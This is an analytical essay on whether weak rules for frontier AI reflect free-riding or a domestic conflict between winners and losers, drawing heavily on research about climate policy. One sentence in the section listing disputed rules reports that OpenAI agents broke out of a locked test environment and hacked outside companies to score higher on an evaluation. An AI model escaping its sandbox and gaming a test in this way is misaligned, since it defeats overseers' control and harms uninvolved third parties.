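# AI risk coordination: free-rider problem or conflict between winners and losers?

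## What free-riding and distributive conflict mean, and which AI rules are at stake

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many researchers and the heads of several of these companies believe that such models could cause severe harm through loss of human control, cyberattacks, or biological weapons built with a model's help. Risk-reducing rules are laws, agreements or binding commitments meant to lower the chance of such harm. There are many proposals for these rules, but governments have adopted few of the stricter ones.

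Two competing explanations for weak AI rules are free-riding and distributive conflict. In free-riding, every country or company would gain if all were careful, but each does best by leaving the expense to the others. In distributive conflict, the groups within a country that would lose from a rule are strong enough to stop it. Political scientists have debated the same two explanations for weak climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) criticized the free-riding account that dominated their field.

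### Public goods, free-riding and two games

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's and nobody can shut others out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* explains. National defence meets both conditions, and so does a lower risk from AI. If American testing keeps a model from helping someone start a pandemic, Brazilians are protected too, and the United States cannot exclude them.

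Safety is the public good here, not AI itself, because AI's owners can sell, ration or refuse access to it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, calls AI a public good and compares it to a city subway, but a company can cut off a customer who stops paying for a chatbot. Owners can therefore offer access in exchange for cooperation.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' effort while making too little oneself. An AI developer free-rides when it skimps on testing but still profits from the public trust that its rivals' testing maintains. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats that trust as something all frontier developers share, because an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident could turn the public against the whole industry.

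The effort can take the form of money or restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* counts both giving up resources, such as by volunteering for military service, and holding back, such as by limiting pollution. Most AI rules call for companies to hold back. The entry also notes that if nobody contributes, nobody is riding free, because there is no effort to ride on. The incentive that prevented the effort is still a free-rider problem, so a world with no AI rules could have a free-rider problem without any free riders.

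Free-rider problems are a type of collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated. Frontier developers would face one if every company preferred an industry-wide year of extra testing to the present pace, but each would lose too much by taking the year alone.

The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to refuse while the other player cooperates, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint refusal, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Refusing earns T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead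 of S against a refuser, so both players refuse and get P when they could have had R. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the game to AI companies, which might all be safer if they all slowed down, though a company that slows alone risks losing to the rest.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, distinguishes fear of losing from free-riding. A free rider avoids the cost of caution, while a racer also takes customers or a military lead from whoever was cautious. Either motive can produce the prisoner's dilemma ranking, T > R > P > S, so the ranking alone does not show which motive is present. Not everyone accepts the prisoner's dilemma label, and one post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

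A more hopeful game is the assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. It is better known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau that *Assurance Game*, an entry in an online dictionary of game theory, retells. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but one who tries alone will almost certainly fail, and either can catch a rabbit without help. Neither gains by deserting a stag hunt that the other has joined, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will join. Two governments are in this position if each would gladly halt the training of a dangerous model once it was sure the other had halted too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

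Which game applies depends partly on whether one actor can mostly solve the problem or many must contribute, a distinction de Neufville (2021) draws in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. If a single reckless developer can cause a disaster, one country's caution provides little protection until the others join, and the situation becomes more like an assurance game.

All of these models treat a country as one player with one set of interests, whereas distributive conflict is a political fight between groups that a policy makes better off and groups that it makes worse off. A compulsory test before an AI system's release causes such a conflict if it protects hospitals from hackers but costs the companies selling the system several months of revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed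 or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. A company that saves money by exposing outsiders to danger saves it whether or not its competitors do the same.

### Two countries and one rule

Suppose two countries can each adopt a rule that limits dangerous AI. Each adoption brings a loss of 4 to the country that adopts and a gain of 3 to both countries, because the protection crosses borders. If both adopt, each gains 6 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2. If neither adopts, each gets 0. If only one adopts, it gains 3 and loses 4, for a net loss of 1, while its neighbour gains 3 and loses nothing.

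Each government then does better by refusing, whatever its neighbour does, so both refuse. If the neighbour adopts, refusing brings 3 and adopting brings 2. If the neighbour refuses, refusing brings 0 and adopting brings −1. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

If the benefit at home rises to 5 and the spillover to the neighbour stays at 3, a country that adopts alone gets 5 − 4 = 1, more than the 0 it gets if neither adopts. If the neighbour has also adopted, adopting brings 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, compared with 3 for refusing. Adopting is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so a government that weighed only the national total would adopt.

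But if the cost of 4 falls entirely on the AI industry, the benefit of 5 is spread thinly over everyone else, and the industry can block the law, then the rule fails in both countries and each country's payoff returns to 0. The table compares these payoffs with those of an assurance game with the same cost, in which each country gains 6 if both adopt and nothing otherwise.

| What one country receives | Benefit at home is 3 | Benefit at home is 5 | Benefit of 6, only if both adopt |
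|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| It adopts alone | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| Only the neighbour adopts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knew only that neither country had the rule could not tell which column had led to the result in the bottom row. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two theories predict the same observable facts, so those facts cannot show which theory is right.

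The cause matters because free-riding and distributive conflict need different remedies. If a rule costs a country 4 and brings it a home benefit of 3, refusing leaves the country better off by 1, whatever its neighbour does. A penalty of more than 1 for refusing therefore makes adoption the better choice for both countries. The penalty works only if someone can detect a refusal, and if inspectors catch only half of refusals, it has to exceed 2. Compensating the industry at home would not help, because the home benefit of 3 cannot cover the cost of 4.

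When the home benefit is 5, the public could pay the industry 4.5 to cover its cost of 4, leaving both 0.5 better off. If compensation looks unfair or unaffordable, the alternative is to remove the industry's power to block the rule, through an election, a court ruling or a stronger regulator. A treaty penalty on the whole country would mostly punish people who already wanted the rule. It would change the industry's position only if the industry itself bore the penalty, for instance through a foreign ban on its products that cost it more than 4.

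Real cases can combine both problems. A country might gain only 3 from acting alone and also have an industry strong enough to defeat the rule. A treaty with good inspections would then still need a legislature willing to ratify it.

### The rules in dispute

Seven kinds of rule come up again and again in the debate over severe AI risk.

- Testing before release obliges a developer to have a model checked for dangerous abilities before customers get it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants qualified outsiders to do the testing and the government to have the power to block a model that fails.
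- Independent evaluators inside companies see unreleased models and internal records, and check whether a company does what it has promised. Leicht, in *Send them in*, would have them sit in the company's chat channels, read its logs and question its executives, because many risky decisions come long before a release.
- Incident reporting obliges companies to notify the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong, so that others can guard against the same failure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would set national standards for it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
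- Legal liability makes a company pay for harm that it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to put AI companies under a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions.
- Limits on open-weight release restrict the publication of models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, since a developer cannot recall the copies. Support for an outright ban is hard to find even among companies that worry about such models: Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated one.
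- Chip export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, so that developers there can train fewer or weaker models.
- Limits on development speed, or pacing, slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for this. Their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not ask for a slowdown now.

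Some of these rules depend on others. For example, a speed limit is hard to enforce if companies can hide their progress. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a model of two competing companies. In the model, safety work advances at speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI, and companies that pace themselves also develop AI at g. A rival sees a company's progress only after a lag L. A company that secretly races through the whole lag builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond. If safety work runs at half of full speed and the lag is one year, the company gains a lead of half a year of full-speed work. An evaluator inside the company shortens the lag and so reduces the gain from cheating.

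Liability also has a gap, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a catastrophe could cost far more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers making the industry collectively liable for the remainder.

The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It also reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. The OpenAI case is also a small, real instance of lost control. Amodei is more tentative about biological weapons and writes only that those risks may soon follow.

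People disagree enormously about how much harm AI could do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and those who see a more than 90% chance. His description leaves out everyone who puts the chance near zero. Some sceptics also suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring fresh accusations that his company uses frightening scenarios as marketing, or wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

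The disagreement over the size of the harm affects the two-country example, because a rule's benefit is an estimate of the harm it prevents. If the benefit at home is 5, it looks as if an industry with a veto blocked the missing rule. If it is 3, the rule's absence looks like free-riding. Someone who puts the benefit at only 1 in each country sees nothing to explain, since joint adoption would leave each country at 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and both are right to do without the rule.

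## How climate researchers came to disagree about the two explanations

Researchers have had far longer to test the two explanations on climate change than on AI. They have more than thirty years of treaties, national laws and elections to study, and they still disagree.

### The received view and the Kyoto Protocol

Climate researchers took the free-riding explanation from economics. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will not pay for something they all share unless somebody compels them or gives each payer a private reward. Each contributor bears the full cost of contributing but gets only a small share of the benefit. The argument fits greenhouse gases because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) quotes the environmental economist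 Robert Stavins's estimate that climate measures would cost almost any government's own territory more than they returned to it.

Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), looked for treaties that countries would keep out of self-interest, since no world government can enforce them. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, *The Economics of Climate Change* (2007), also treated climate change as a problem of international collective action. Nordhaus (2015), who proposed a club of countries that would put tariffs on outsiders, called free-riding "the fundamental reason" for the failure to agree on large cuts. He also described free-riding across generations, in which people alive now enjoy the consumption that high emissions allow and their descendants are worse off as a result.

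Thomas Hale, a scholar of public policy at Oxford, sums up the free-rider view in a 2018 talk on *Catalytic Cooperation* by saying that everyone would be better off if the world solved the problem, but nobody wants to act unless everyone else does, and free-riding is easier than contributing. That summary combines two games. Someone who will act if everyone else does is playing an assurance game, while someone who would rather free-ride even then is in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the later disagreement comes from mixing the two, because they imply different responses from a country when its neighbours act.

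The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed in 1997, closely follows the standard free-rider explanation. Industrialized countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. The limits would take effect only after 55 countries had ratified, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions, so no government would be bound alone. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, describes the penalties as an attempt to deter free-riding. Developing countries had no targets, a point that American opponents of the treaty stressed.

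### Aklin and Mildenberger's challenge

Researchers have objected to the free-rider view of climate politics since at least 2001, when Paterson says he made an early version of the objection. Aklin and Mildenberger sharpened the objection in 2020 by asking what the world would look like if free-riding really drove climate policy. They reasoned that the strong version of the theory makes three predictions.

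- Governments will not adopt costly climate policies until an institution exists that can restrain free riders.
- Governments reciprocate, so each does more when others do more and less when others do less.
- If a pivotal state defects, meaning one so large that the others' efforts make little sense without it, the rest stop too.

In weaker versions of the free-rider explanation, some countries will act alone, but worry about free riders keeps effort lower than it would otherwise be. These versions are much harder to disprove. Nobody can observe how much a country would have done in a world without free riders, so almost any level of effort is consistent with them.

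If distributive conflict explains climate policy, the expectations differ on all three points. A country would adopt climate policy when the groups that gain from it defeat the groups that lose, with or without a treaty. Its policy would not follow its neighbours' policies. A large state's exit would have little effect on other countries unless it changed who held power there.

Aklin and Mildenberger began with the timing of the first carbon taxes. Finland introduced one in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, six years before Kyoto. These governments imposed costs on their own citizens without an agreement to stop other countries from free-riding. This is strong evidence against the strong version of the free-rider explanation, but weaker evidence against the weak versions, because Sweden soon taxed industry at a far lower rate than households. Sweden may have been protecting its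 exporters from competitors in countries without a tax, as the free-rider explanation would suggest, or industry may have lobbied better than households did, as the distributive conflict explanation would suggest.

The American exit from the Kyoto Protocol comes close to a natural test of the prediction about pivotal states. The United States was the world's largest emitter when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. If the other countries had been cooperating only on condition that everyone did, they should have given up. Instead, they finished the rulebook, the protocol came into force in 2005, and the European Union opened its market in emissions permits the same year. Aklin and Mildenberger conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty exists to address free-riding.

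As a third line of evidence, Aklin and Mildenberger cite surveys in which more than 60% of Americans wanted their country to act even if others did not. If voters do not insist on reciprocity, it is harder to explain why their representatives would, unless someone else is urging them to.

The United States is the hardest case for them, because American politicians often talked about free riders. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that did not also bind developing countries to scheduled limits within the same period. In 2001 Bush complained that Kyoto would hurt the American economy and required too little of poorer countries.

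Aklin and Mildenberger read the episode differently. On their reading, opponents of climate policy cite free-riding because worrying that other countries will cheat is easier to defend in public than protecting donors from losses. Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. As a candidate in 2000, Bush promised mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but he dropped the promise within weeks of taking office. China's and India's emissions policies had not changed in those weeks, but his party's allies in the coal and oil industries had been pressing him. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* also recounts how oil interests lobbied before he left Kyoto.

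This is a strong claim about motives, and the American record does not settle it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave critics part of what Byrd–Hagel had asked for, since China and India both made pledges. Donald Trump withdrew the United States anyway and still complained that the deal let China off lightly, as if he were using the language of reciprocity to justify opposition he held for other reasons. But China's pledge allowed its emissions to go on rising for years, and nobody could enforce it, so a senator who sincerely cared about reciprocity could have opposed Paris as well. As in the two-country example, both explanations fit the same behavior.

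Aklin and Mildenberger's second main finding has held up better than their first. They argue that even where the facts fit free-riding, the same facts fit a domestic conflict between winners and losers. To show that free-riding is the cause, a scholar therefore has to find evidence that only free-riding would produce.

### What voters say about other countries' efforts

Tingley and Tomz, whose work predates this dispute by seven years, wanted to know whether ordinary citizens would support reciprocity, a strategy on which much cooperation theory depends. In a 1996 passage that they quote, the political scientist Hugh Ward described how the European Union might press ahead with cuts as long as the other large northern economies did, and scrap its plans if they failed to. A democracy's threat to do this is credible only if its voters would support it.

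Most people surveyed did not make their support for climate action depend on what other countries did. In a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, an average of 79% said their side should do as much as it could even if others did less. The figure was 76% among Americans. The rest were conditional cooperators, who accept a cost only if others do too. A World Bank poll in sixteen countries, most of them developing, asked separately what to do if the 2009 Copenhagen summit produced an agreement and what to do if it failed. Tingley and Tomz combined the answers to sort people into more precise groups.

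| Position | Average of 16 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Act whatever others do | 86% | 73% |
| Hold back whatever others do | 4% | 13% |
| Act only if others do | 8% | 12% |
| Act only if others do not | 3% | 3% |

People in the bottom row are the true free riders of economic theory.

Some of this support may be insincere, since telling an interviewer that one's country should act requires no sacrifice. Tingley and Tomz checked by comparing respondents who expected action to raise energy prices with those who did not. In every country, support for unconditional action was at least as high among those who expected higher prices. This makes the support more credible, though it could still fall once people's bills actually rose.

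They also ran their own survey of 708 American adults, recruited online, asking what the United States should do with its fossil fuel use under five scenarios for the rest of the world. Answers ranged from −100, for a large increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their consumption steady, and it did not fall when they burned more. It rose to 64 when others made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. Only 3% wanted the United States to burn more fuel to punish a country that had broken its word, while 37% would cut off trade with it. If the country had broken a treaty, 51% would cut off trade.

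The sample was 53% Democratic and 25% Republican, but the pattern was similar in both parties. Republicans were slightly more inclined than Democrats to emulate other countries consistently.

In a footnote, Tingley and Tomz ask why governments in rich countries do so little if most people there want unilateral action. They suggest that interest groups may be blocking action, or that leaders may be holding back to extract concessions from other countries. These are the same two explanations, and a survey of voters cannot distinguish between them.

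In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) later tested whether one government's pledge raises support for ambitious climate policy abroad. In three experiments in ten major emitting countries, unconditional pledges raised support, but offers of the form "we will if you will", which are standard in climate diplomacy, did not.

### The objection that standard models predict something else

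Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, made the more basic objection that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions the theory of collective action does not make. Standard models imply neither reciprocity nor inaction in the absence of a treaty. In their view, evidence against those predictions therefore does not help show how much free-riding explains.

A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose two countries each gain 3 from every unit of emissions that either of them cuts. Cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2 in total, so each further unit costs roughly *a*, and the cost per unit rises as the country cuts more. A country that cares only about itself cuts 3 units, because any further cut would cost it more than the 3 it gains per unit. It does this without a treaty. It also cuts 3 units whether its neighbour cuts none or 6, because the neighbour's cuts change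 neither the gain from one more unit nor its cost.

There is still a free-rider problem here. If both countries cut 3 units, each gets 3 × 6 − 4.5 = 13.5. Both would prefer to cut 6, which gives each 3 × 12 − 18 = 18. But a country that cuts only 3 while the other cuts 6 gets 3 × 9 − 4.5 = 22.5, so neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Even without a treaty, both countries would introduce modest carbon taxes out of self-interest, and each would keep its tax if the other withdrew from a treaty. This matches the history Aklin and Mildenberger describe, except for the size of the effort.

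Many formal models also assume that each extra unit of protection matters less as the total grows. Suppose the gain from one more unit is 9 minus the total that both countries have already cut. Each country then does best by cutting half of what remains when its neighbour's cut is subtracted from 9. If the neighbour cuts 3, the country also cuts 3. If the neighbour cuts nothing, the country cuts 4.5, and if the neighbour cuts 5, the country cuts 2. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes, because one country's effort takes the place of another's.

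| What happens | Strong free-riding view, as Aklin and Mildenberger state it | Standard free-riding model | Distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty exists | Countries do nothing costly | Countries do something, but too little | Countries act where winners beat losers |
| Other countries do more | A country does more | It does the same or less | It does the same unless home politics shift |
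| A pivotal state quits | The others stop | The others carry on or do more | The others carry on unless home politics shift |

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They identified three concerns in the comment but kept the position stated in their title.

Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right on the logic. Finland's 1990 carbon tax does not refute a model in which self-interested countries do a little on their own. But if the model allows for action before treaties and after defections, those events cannot support it either, and the middle and right-hand columns of the table become hard to tell apart. Their comment therefore strengthens the point about observational equivalence.

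Aklin and Mildenberger did not invent the strong version of the free-rider explanation, in which governments wait for one another to act. Ward's account of the European Union describes it, and so does Hale's summary of what scholars and policymakers typically think. Kyoto's entry threshold makes sense only if governments are waiting for one another. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against the strong version, whatever the formal models imply.

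### Countries that move together

One prediction in the table could help distinguish the two explanations. If countries' efforts are substitutes, as the free-rider explanation assumes, a country should do less when others do more. Distributive conflict gives no reason to expect that. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, looked for this negative relationship and found a positive one.

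The main data are the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024. Melnick compared each country's lawmaking in a given year with the number of laws that all other countries had passed the year before. The regression controls for each country's fixed characteristics and its own steady trend over time. When other countries had passed twice as many laws, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass at least one the following year. The average chance was 33.5%. Melnick then ran the same analysis on two indices of how strict climate policies are, which cover 40 and 50 mostly large economies. On both indices, a one-point rise in the other countries' average was associated with a rise of about 0.85 points in a country's own score.

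The relationship is large, but the number of laws passed by "everyone else" is nearly the same for every country in a given year, so the comparison is effectively between years. Anything that pushed many governments to act at once, such as cheaper solar panels or an alarming scientific report, would therefore look like countries responding to each other. Country trends account for steady changes but not sudden ones. Melnick acknowledges this and describes the results as conditional correlations that probe an assumption, not as estimates of cause and effect.

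A second test uses American presidential elections to try to get closer to a cause. Trump's victory in November 2016 gave other governments reason to expect less climate action from the United States, and Joe Biden's in November 2020 gave them reason to expect more. If efforts were substitutes, other countries should have passed more climate laws after the first election and fewer after the second. After Biden's win, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, against an average of 11.6%. After Trump's win it fell by 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate therefore does not support Melnick's claim that other countries followed suit in 2016 and enacted fewer laws.

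The Biden result also needs some caution. The estimate uses about four years of data on each side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic, the spending packages that followed it and the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. Melnick reports that the result holds after adjusting for calendar month and each country's own trend. But laws can take a year or more to draft, so their timing is a rough guide to what governments thought when Biden was elected.

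To explain why countries might move together, Melnick adds learning to the ordinary public goods model. Nobody knows how well a green economy will pay. Each country has some private information, and a country that spends heavily reveals that it expects good returns. Country *i* receives

θ × √(total effort) − (its cost per unit × its own effort),

where θ is the unknown payoff from going green. The square root supplies the temptation to free-ride, since each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Learning works through θ, because country 2 sees what country 1 did and revises its estimate.

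Suppose effort costs country 2 a quarter of a point per unit, and it wants total effort to reach 4 units if it thinks θ is 1, or 16 if it thinks θ is 2. If country 1 puts in 3 units, and country 2 infers that θ is about 1, country 2 adds 1 unit to reach 4. If country 1 is much more optimistic and puts in 12 units, and country 2 infers that θ is about 2, country 2 adds 4 units to reach 16. Country 2 does more in the second case because country 1 did more. If country 2 had learned nothing from the 12 units and still thought θ was 1, it would have added nothing, because 12 already exceeds the 4 it wanted. Melnick's central result is that the learning effect outweighs the free-riding effect when country 2's optimism is large relative to its reluctance to spend on policies with unknown returns, and otherwise free-riding is stronger.

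The evidence for learning is thinner than the evidence that countries move together. Using polls from 31 countries in Europe and Latin America, Melnick shows that policy is stricter in years when a country's citizens rate climate change as more serious. But the model concerns beliefs about economic returns, not about how serious the problem is. Distributive conflict could also explain why a government tightens policy when voters are worried. In a second data set, about 900 climate negotiators and scientists rated ten countries' pledges. Higher ratings were followed by stricter policy, but the effect is tiny, around 0.02 on a ten-point scale for each step in the rating.

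Melnick's case studies have the same ambiguity. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, unexpectedly promised to cut emissions 34% below their expected level by 2020, despite resistance from Eskom, the country's power utility. Zuma never explained why. China, India and Brazil had also made ambitious pledges, and Melnick treats the episode as suggestive evidence that countries follow their peers, but it also shows a government overriding a powerful domestic loser.

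### Following upward but not downward

Several other researchers have found that countries respond to each other, which is in tension with Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments act regardless of what other countries do. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, found that countries strengthened their targets at Glasgow more when their closest political partners had set strong targets under Paris. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* reports that national action spread in step with landmark international agreements. Treaties may not be necessary for a country to act, but they probably make some difference, unless something else caused both the treaties and the national laws.

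Three studies using different methods found a similar pattern, though none of the researchers was looking for it. Tingley and Tomz's respondents wanted to do more when foreigners did more, but did not want to do less when foreigners did less. Melnick found that lawmaking rose after the election that promised more American effort and did not clearly fall after the one that promised less. Aklin and his co-authors found that a pledge raises support abroad when it comes without conditions. Each method has its own flaws, so the pattern could be luck. If it is real, climate politics has some reciprocity, mostly of the helpful kind, and the retaliation that was supposed to hold agreements together is largely missing.

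In *Catalytic Cooperation*, Hale (2020) argues that cutting emissions differs from the textbook public good in three ways: it often brings private gains as well, some countries want it much more than others, and each round of action makes the next cheaper or more attractive. Countries that act early therefore change the costs and benefits for everyone else. In an earlier working paper, Hale sees the difficulty more in starting and spreading action than in containing free riders, and treats the Paris Agreement, with its voluntary pledges that countries revisit every few years, as an institution built for that purpose. Hale also acknowledges that Paris cannot force laggards to act, and that the industries that stand to lose everything will fight harder as the shift away from fossil fuels continues. That last point is close to Colgan, Green and Hale's (2021) argument about asset revaluation.

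Fewer researchers now insist on one explanation. According to Melnick, Kennard and Schnakenberg hold that disagreement inside countries is compatible with free-riding between them. The economist Bård Harstad includes lobbying, elections and party turnover in models of global public goods. He finds that domestic forces can make cooperation harder, but that a carefully designed treaty can also make use of them. Even Robert Keohane, whose 1984 book *After Hegemony* is a founding text of cooperation theory, has turned to domestic politics. Keohane (2025), in *Green Backlash and Climate Change Policies*, proposes hypotheses about when climate measures provoke a backlash at home and abroad.

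### Which tests work outside climate policy

Some of these tests would work on almost any rule with costs at home and benefits abroad. The best one follows from the claim about borrowed language. People who oppose a rule because other countries will not adopt it should drop or soften their objection once other countries do, while people who oppose it because of what it costs them will find a new objection. The test needs a case in which other countries did adopt the rule, and the Paris Agreement was only partly such a case.

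A powerful state's exit or return can also help test the two theories in any field, provided that the researcher writes down beforehand what each theory predicts. The dispute over 2001 went on so long partly because one side thought that free-riding theory predicted collapse and the other did not. Tingley and Tomz's survey questions also transfer easily. They ask what a country should do if others agree, and then what it should do if they do not, which can separate people who want reciprocity from people who would ride free. It is better to state the cost in the question than to leave respondents to guess it.

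The fact that someone acted before there was a treaty is less useful. It refutes the belief that nobody will move first, which is worth doing where people hold that belief, but it does not refute the standard free-rider model.

Melnick's comparison of countries over time needs 35 years of laws from 200 jurisdictions, and few subjects have such records. It also depends on a feature of the climate that other dangers may lack. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so countries' cuts add up and one country's can replace another's. Free-riding theory therefore predicts a negative relationship, in which each country does less when others do more. Where safety depends on the least careful party, a positive relationship like the one Melnick found would not be evidence against free-riding. If several villages each maintain a section of a dam, strengthening one section does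 little good while the next one crumbles, so even a village that cares only about itself will repair more when its neighbours do.

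## The case that AI safety is a free-rider problem

In the free-rider view of AI risk, a developer bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefits with others. A frontier developer that holds a model back for six months of extra testing loses six months of sales and perhaps its lead. If the testing prevents a catastrophe, its rivals, foreign governments and billions of people who will never be its customers also benefit. A company that weighs only its own interests will therefore stop testing earlier than the rest of the world would like.

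In its strongest form, the argument holds even if every developer understands the danger, expects to suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, and sincerely prefers a world in which they all slow down. Each still has a reason to continue, because slowing down alone would harm its own interests a great deal and reduce the total danger only a little. On this view, weak rules are an outcome that nobody wanted, whereas in a distributive conflict some parties gain from them.

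### Under-supplied research and the race for a prize

People who make this argument often merge two mechanisms. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford and several partner institutions, describes one of them, free-riding in the strict sense. Suppose any one of five companies could develop a method for detecting deceptive AI models at a cost of 10, and the method would be worth 4 to each of them. The five would gain 20 in total, but the company that developed the method would gain only 4, so each leaves the work to the others and nobody does it.

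The other mechanism is a race for a prize. Suppose each of the five companies could delay its next release by three months. If all five delay, each loses 2 in postponed sales. If only one delays, it loses 12 because customers move to its rivals. A rule that binds all five would cut a delaying company's loss from 12 to 2 without government subsidies. The detection method would still cost its inventor 10 whatever the others do, so it needs a grant, a tax or a joint fund.

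Free-riding and racing can push companies in opposite directions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release AI systems that might prove unsafe. In the model, a first-mover advantage makes companies release too early, but some companies free-ride by waiting too long so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable. A company that publishes such work may be helping its rivals overtake it, so fear of losing the race adds to the usual reluctance to fund work that everyone will use.

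*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each mechanism matters, using a model of three competing labs. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. It would take 69 months if a common rule held every lab to the research effort that is best for them jointly.

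Gan then removes each of the two mechanisms in turn. One is the contest for the prize. The other, the equivalent of strict free-riding, is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less, and the average over the two orders is 65%. If the risk is only 25%, the average is 44%. Both mechanisms are therefore large in this model, and which is larger depends on how dangerous AI is.

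The split is less certain than it looks from these percentages. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition for the prize so that the labs in the model would race that fast. Anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as impatient investors or overconfidence, would therefore count as competition for the prize.

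### Why the least careful developer matters

Some public goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, because a country that deflects an asteroid saves all the others. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, expects somebody to provide it, since at least one country could probably do it and would find it worthwhile. Other public goods depend on the weakest effort, or on every country refraining from something, as with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

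AI safety depends partly on the best single effort and partly on what every developer does. A reliable method for controlling advanced models would resemble asteroid defence, in that one successful effort could protect everyone, provided that its inventor shared it and other developers used it. Free-riding is a smaller problem in such cases if one actor cares enough to pay for everything. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might fill this role in AI safety. But the method would give no protection against the models of a developer that ignored it.

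*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if avoiding disaster takes a certain level of caution, the more actors there are, the more likely one is to fall short. Some will tolerate more risk than others, or care more about profit. If the careful developers refuse to cut corners in response, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

A calculation shows how different this is from climate change. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a fifth has a 20% chance, and the chances are independent. The total risk is about 23.2%. If the four careful developers each halve their risk, the total falls to 21.6%. If the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 13.5%. Developers who use similar methods might well fail together, which would change the totals, but the careless developer would still account for most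 of the danger.

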